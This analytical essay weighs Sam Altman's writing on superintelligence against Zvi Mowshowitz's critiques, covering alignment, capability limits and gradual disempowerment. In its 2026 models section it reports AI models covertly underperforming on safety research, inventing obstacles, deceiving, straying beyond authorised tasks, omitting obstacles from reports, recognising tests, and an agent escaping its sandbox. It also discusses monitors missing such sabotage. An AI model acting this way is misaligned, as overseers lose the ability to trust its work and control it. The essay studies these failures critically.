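Altman's one example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, whose algorithm keeps people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. Mowshowitz finds the example helpful in many ways, but he points out that the feeds are aligned with the companies that run them, which want attention and get it. He grants that this may not serve the companies' real interests, but assumes it probably does. He also says that everyone knows how to build a feed that serves users better and why companies don't. If so, feeds show what happens when a company with the wrong incentives has a system that does what the company wants, and solving the technical problem of alignment would not change that system.

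The example also leaves open whose goals should count. Mowshowitz imagines a feed that matches each user's true preferences so well that people use social media too much or make too few new friends. Such a feed would be aligned with its users but might still work against what people collectively want. He considers the general alignment problem vastly harder than fixing a feed.

He then quotes an exchange between Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research. Lifland was most concerned that nobody would be able to align superintelligence with *any* goal. He thought Altman had described a milder problem, in which developers can give an AI short-term goals but not long-term ones. Ladish replied that anyone who can align an AI with a long-term goal can align it with some goal, so Altman's target includes Lifland's. He called Altman "wildly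 optimistic" but didn't think the target was wrong. Lifland answered that Altman's example still gave the wrong impression.

Ladish is right about Altman's definition of the alignment problem, and solving the problem as defined would also remove Lifland's worry. But Lifland is right about Altman's example, social media feeds. Companies can already control their feeds, so a reader who learns about alignment from this example will conclude that controlling an AI is easy and that only choosing its goals is hard.

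### What OpenAI's models did in 2026

Three of OpenAI's models provide evidence on which kind of failure is more common, though none of them is a superintelligence. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Mowshowitz relayed the finding in *AI #194* (2026).

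This is much closer to Lifland's worry than to Altman's example. A feed that keeps people scrolling does what its owner wants, whereas OpenAI gained nothing from sabotaged research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. A more charitable interpretation is that the model had decent values and acted on them dishonestly, though its owner still couldn't rely on it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases.

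The finding also weakens the method Altman outlined in 2023, which relies on AI to help check other AI and eventually to invent better alignment techniques. A model that secretly does poor work on safety research fails at the work this method depends on, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the poor work.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, looked worse. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the October release because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal's account mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company found the problems through testing and gave up a release. It also means that a newer model was less aligned than the company had expected, more than a year after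 Altman wrote that the least likely part of the work was done.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. It scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, though OpenAI says that added instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce this. The model also showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was testing it, which makes the workplace result less reassuring. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than it does at work, so the score alone can't show whether its behaviour has really improved.

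Altman could reply that this is how iteration is supposed to work. In 2023 he argued for releasing successively stronger systems so that people would have more than one chance to get AGI right, and OpenAI found and published these faults. But iteration corrects only the faults that somebody notices, so the underperformance that went unnoticed matters more than the cancelled release.

### Altman's call for limits

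In 2026 Altman returned to the subject he had left out. In June he and Pachocki wrote that powerful systems must stay "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control." On 18 November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

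They propose that limits should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of its sandbox. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

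In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman treated solving alignment as the first step, which would make it safe to spread superintelligence widely. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a more recent passage in which he and Brockman write that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". This changes Altman's earlier argument, because solving alignment is no longer enough to make that spread safe.

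OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model's loss, L, is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a sample, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a model to predict a huge body of text is the process to track, because most other techniques merely use the intelligence that comes from it.

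Mowshowitz welcomed the idea. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he thanked the company for publishing its scores even though this hurt its own interests, but he said that perplexity misses at least half of what matters because it covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. OpenAI's own graph supports his objection. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, so a limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between.

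He also objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 600. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, the first has an average loss of 2.4 and a perplexity of 11, while the second has an average loss of 3 and a perplexity of 20. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, but not for differences in the companies' training data.

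A limit on perplexity would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast among models with equal perplexity as among the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same share applied to the leading models, which gain 14 points a year, they would gain about 7 under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly, because companies facing a cap would put more effort into the methods it didn't cover.

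In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's essay, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if an outside body sets the thresholds and judges the safeguards, but fair if each company does so for itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at least gave numbers the same day. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei had earlier called for 60 days.

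Altman was blunter in an *a16z* podcast interview released on 6 December. He said his confidence that OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, although *The Gentle Singularity* had presented the early form of the same process as a reason for optimism. He didn't think the limits had to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter, but he gave no estimate of how quickly that would happen. The time horizons of AI models, meanwhile, are doubling every few months.

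These statements largely answer the February charge, at least from late 2026, because Altman now describes loss of control under his own name. They only partly answer the June charge. A rule that developers must prove their safeguards before going further is better than an instruction to solve alignment, but it doesn't supply the safeguards.

In *AI #197* (2026), published before the interview, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's essay "excellent" but wrote that refusing to hand the future to AI is not itself a plan. He sees no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence, and he thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one without a good plan for what comes after. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he said that not building superintelligence was the only alternative he knew of that was no worse than a handover. He praised a post by Boaz Barak, one of the three people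 Altman had thanked for reviewing drafts of *Three Observations*. Barak wants to use AI to monitor and control other AI, and warns that people will quickly lose control on the present path. Mowshowitz agreed with the warning but thought the method amounted to small improvements and hope.

Altman and Mowshowitz now agree about the danger but disagree about what to do while the alignment problem is unsolved. Altman and Brockman still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and would stop at a threshold if the safeguards weren't ready. Mowshowitz would not start towards superintelligence without a plan. An experiment could show whether Altman is right to trust the safeguards. Researchers would secretly train some models to do poor work on chosen projects, mix them with normal models, and count how many the monitors caught. They would then repeat the test with models increasingly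 more capable than the monitors. If the catch rate held up, moving from one threshold to the next would be defensible. If it fell, the limit on capability would have to stay where monitoring still worked.

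## Whether cheap AI for everyone would leave people in charge

Altman relies mainly on falling prices to spread the power of superintelligence. In *Three Observations*, he writes that by 2035 everyone should have "access to unlimited genius to direct however they can imagine." If falling prices aren't enough, a "compute budget" could guarantee every person on Earth some amount of AI to use. Under the plan in *The Gentle Singularity*, society would also set broad bounds on what users can do.

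In his February warning about capital and labour, Altman said the problem "may require early intervention." But he expects AGI to give individuals more impact than ever before, and suggests that within a decade everyone on Earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. Mowshowitz replied that this is physically impossible, because there aren't enough atoms within reach. Some kinds of impact are also relative, since only one candidate can win an election, however brilliant every candidate's advisers are.

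### Collective wishes and individual requests

Mowshowitz calls the plan in "The Gentle Singularity" contradictory. He asks how the same AI can act on what people collectively want and still leave users a lot of freedom, and who decides what the collective wants.

Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 100 university places, each with a 10% chance. One applicant gets an AI to coach her for months and perfect her essays, which raises her chance to 50%. If all 1,000 do the same, each is back at 10%, and every family has paid for the coaching. The families might all prefer that nobody had this help, but each wants it as long as the others can get it. An AI that serves its user would grant all 1,000 requests, even though acting on the families' collective wish would mean refusing them all.

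Altman's broad bounds could resolve the conflict. Society could ban AI coaching for admissions and leave people free to use AI for everything else, much as it limits how fast people drive but not where they go. "Contradictory" is therefore a little strong. But somebody has to foresee each conflict and write a rule that clever agents can't evade, and every new rule takes away some of the freedom Altman promises. Altman says the world should start discussing the bounds soon, and Mowshowitz complains that Altman leaves that discussion to others.

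Ten months later, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, and not only by AI laboratories. He promised users "very broad latitude" but said OpenAI would err on the side of caution where it was uncertain and relax its limits as evidence came in. Until a democratic process exists, then, OpenAI sets the limits for its own users. He also expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that this principle reserves the company's right to change course.

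### Competition between agents

In February Mowshowitz asked what would happen when people told their unlimited geniuses to fight each other, and how anyone would dare make an important decision without handing it to the AI. People could lose influence by handing over decisions even if nobody fights. Two companies might use equally good AI, but at one a manager takes a day to approve each decision, while the other lets its AI decide within a minute. If the manager rarely improves on the AI's choice, the slower company loses customers until it drops the approval step or closes, even if its owners wanted to keep people in charge.

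By June, Mowshowitz was asking how a world of widely spread AI could avoid "inevitable gradual disempowerment." In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the argument a month before Altman's first essay.

The researchers begin with the economy, the state and culture, which now serve people fairly well. People keep it that way partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, and the researchers consider that dependence the more important safeguard, though a less visible one. Workers receive about 60% of US output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. As AI takes over the work, wages shrink, and people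 lose influence as workers and customers. Companies also stop training people for tasks that AI may soon do, which makes workers easier to replace.

Losses in one system then spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and friendlier laws bring them more profit. In the end people can't direct resources or events, and may not be able to secure what they need to live. This can happen without any AI plotting against people, even if each one does exactly what its operator asked.

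The early stages could feel like success. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of income going to people falls from 50% to 10%. People's total income doubles, but they direct a tenth of the economy instead of half. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) challenges an assumption behind such accounts, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection has some force, because chip factories and power grids depend on working institutions, and a society that was falling apart might stop producing better AI. It is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which the economy thrives and nothing interrupts progress. Even where the objection holds, it implies a social breakdown,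 which doesn't fit the gentle singularity Altman describes.

A better reply for Altman is that people with superintelligent advisers would see the danger and act together to stop it. Similarly, the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest include AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But as with university places, the result depends on whether the AI follows collective wishes or those of each user. An AI that acts on collective wishes might refuse to help a company remove its last human decision-makers, while one that does what its user asks would help that company and all its competitors. Altman's plan therefore protects people from gradual disempowerment only as far as it limits what users can do, and he doesn't say how far those limits should go.

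### Giving power away

Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone would spread power voluntarily, because that has rarely happened. He asks how calls to keep AI from being too concentrated in any one country fit with "all the 'America must win the race' talk." OpenAI was contributing to that talk. In a policy document from the same month as Altman's essay, OpenAI (2025) called it vital that AI around the world be built on American rather than Chinese technology. It offered to help other countries build data centres and give their citizens a customised ChatGPT. Such a deal gives people in those countries access to AI but leaves an American company in charge of the model.

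The best evidence against Mowshowitz is an offer OpenAI reportedly made in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), the company proposed to give the US government shares through a new public fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion, and that the fund was modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

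The offer is generous by corporate standards but small for each citizen. Divided among about 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion is $125 each, and a fund that paid out 4% a year would send each of them $5 a year. A 5% shareholder also couldn't outvote the other shareholders. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory transfer of 50% that would share control too, through voting shares and seats on the board, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported separately that his bill would let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans.

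Altman's older idea went further than the offer of cheap AI. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes his proposal to tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the public fund kept those shares, it would own over a fifth of each company after ten years and half after 28. If the shares carried voting rights, this would transfer real power to the fund.

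### Why governments need their citizens

Altman expects a new social contract to emerge gradually. Mowshowitz answers that the foundations of social contract theory fail in a world with superintelligence. A social contract is an agreement, usually unspoken, in which people accept a government's authority in return for protection and rights. It lasts because both sides need it. Mowshowitz doubts that people could demand or enforce one if superintelligence did everything they could otherwise contribute.

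Kulveit and colleagues explain the mechanism, which he does not. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, and this need helped to spread schooling and political rights. Even dictators need guards who will obey them. Taxes on AI profits could fund the state, and AI could police the streets and draft the laws. The researchers compare this with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

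Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway and Alaska remain democratic, which suggests strong institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. But Norwegians and Alaskans still work, pay taxes of some kind and serve in the police, so neither place shows what happens when a government no longer depends on its people.

Mowshowitz disagrees with many science fiction writers and concedes that the elite in a very rich future would choose to treat less fortunate people rather well, even though nothing would force them to. This is plausible, since if a good life for everyone cost 1% of a vast output, even slightly generous owners might pay for it. But they could also stop paying, and the recipients couldn't respond by striking or refusing to pay taxes. The concession also assumes that the elite are people who still control their AI.

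### Yglesias's question

In June Altman didn't name any of the new policies he thought a richer world could consider. Even Pethokoukis, who sympathised with him, had to guess that he meant some kind of universal income. The political writer Matt Yglesias wished that Altman and others would say which ideas they had in mind. Shortly before, in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Yglesias had complained that technology people describe AI's benefits in the abstract, when policymaking is largely about dealing with downsides.

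Mowshowitz partly defended Altman by imagining an honest Altman, who would say that the world isn't rich enough yet to adopt such policies. Many of them will force people to trade away something they hold sacred, and whoever takes a side early gets attacked before anyone accepts that the choice is necessary. "There's no winning doing this," Mowshowitz wrote. His imagined Altman would add that if people end up rich, alive and in control, they can work out the details then, with superintelligent help.

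He called the point about early attacks a strong argument, but objected that people may not be able to enforce a social contract by then. I don't see how his defence can answer that objection. If people's bargaining power shrinks as AI improves, they should settle the contract's terms while employers and governments still need them. Altman's February remark about early intervention also supports settling them early.

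OpenAI published its answer, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. The Decoder lists the paper's main proposals as a public wealth fund that pays citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The paper also treats access to AI as necessary for taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. This builds on the idea of a compute budget, as did an earlier article by OpenAI's head of policy, *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025).

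Critics attacked OpenAI's paper, as Mowshowitz had predicted. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) praised its deregulation but condemned its redistribution and central planning in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that other critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill with audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster much like those the company now proposed. A kinder explanation is that OpenAI wanted the federal government, rather than a state, to make such rules.

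But Mowshowitz was wrong that speaking up gains nothing. More than 400 people and organisations responded, and OpenAI is funding 14 independent projects to develop the ideas, with results due in 2027. The funding is a modest $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Fortune reported that Altman first pitched public ownership to President Trump in early 2025, so by the time of the June essay he had at least one policy in mind and was discussing it in private.

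OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives Yglesias the list of ideas he asked for, but not much of the detail. It calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and leaves open how to finance its proposed wealth fund. The fund would also make citizens more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues had warned that when a government hands out AI wealth instead of taxing wages, it gains economic leverage over its people while they lose their leverage over it.

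The paper also retreats from "unlimited genius". In a passage Gardels quotes, OpenAI says taking part in the economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", some of which may need controls for safety. People would get useful, affordable AI instead. Such controls are a sensible precaution, but they leave the strongest systems with whoever is allowed to run them.

### Access and control

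Access to AI is the ability to use it, while control is the power to decide which models exist, what they refuse to do, and when to change them or switch them off. Access has spread very quickly. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that a billion people use ChatGPT, but concedes that broad access is "only part of the equation." OpenAI can still alter the service overnight for all of those users.

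Lower prices don't close the gap between small and large users. If one person spends $20 a month on AI and a company spends $2 billion, the company buys 100 million times as much. When the price falls tenfold, both get ten times as much, and the ratio stays the same. Giving everyone an equal compute budget would raise the minimum without limiting how much more the company could buy.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, transfer some control because their developer can't withdraw a copy that somebody already has. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* makes a similar case for the company's own release, which lets governments keep sensitive data under local control. Microsoft (2026) warns that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers." In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put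 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, only about three months behind the best public closed models.

A three-month lag matters more when progress is fast. At the doubling rate METR found for the length of task AI can complete, a model three months behind handles tasks a little over half as long. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) also points out that large models need expensive chips and skilled operators, so most people still depend on a few hosting companies. Mowshowitz doesn't want frontier models to spread this way anyway, and wrote in February that releasing the weights of OpenAI's models would endanger US national security and make human extinction more likely.

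Raschka compared only public models, and the laboratories have stronger ones. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they sell. They may have good reasons, but as a result only a few companies can use the most capable AI. The means of building more are also concentrated. The Next Web reported in October that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to future spending, though the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

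On this evidence, Altman is right that access is spreading, and Mowshowitz is right that control has not spread with it. It is harder to tell whether people in general are losing control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how well democratic processes still influence policy. Researchers could also compare similar companies that do and don't require human approval for important decisions. If those that require it keep their customers as AI improves, competition isn't forcing people out of these decisions. If they steadily lose customers, the central step in the argument for gradual disempowerment holds.

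Labour's share of income, another of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, is already falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure of 60%, but they use a broader definition of labour income, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a decline. The share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, and an investment boom can raise profits faster than wages for a while. A fall caused by the boom should reverse when the boom ends. If AI is replacing workers, the share should keep falling, and fall fastest in the industries that automate most.
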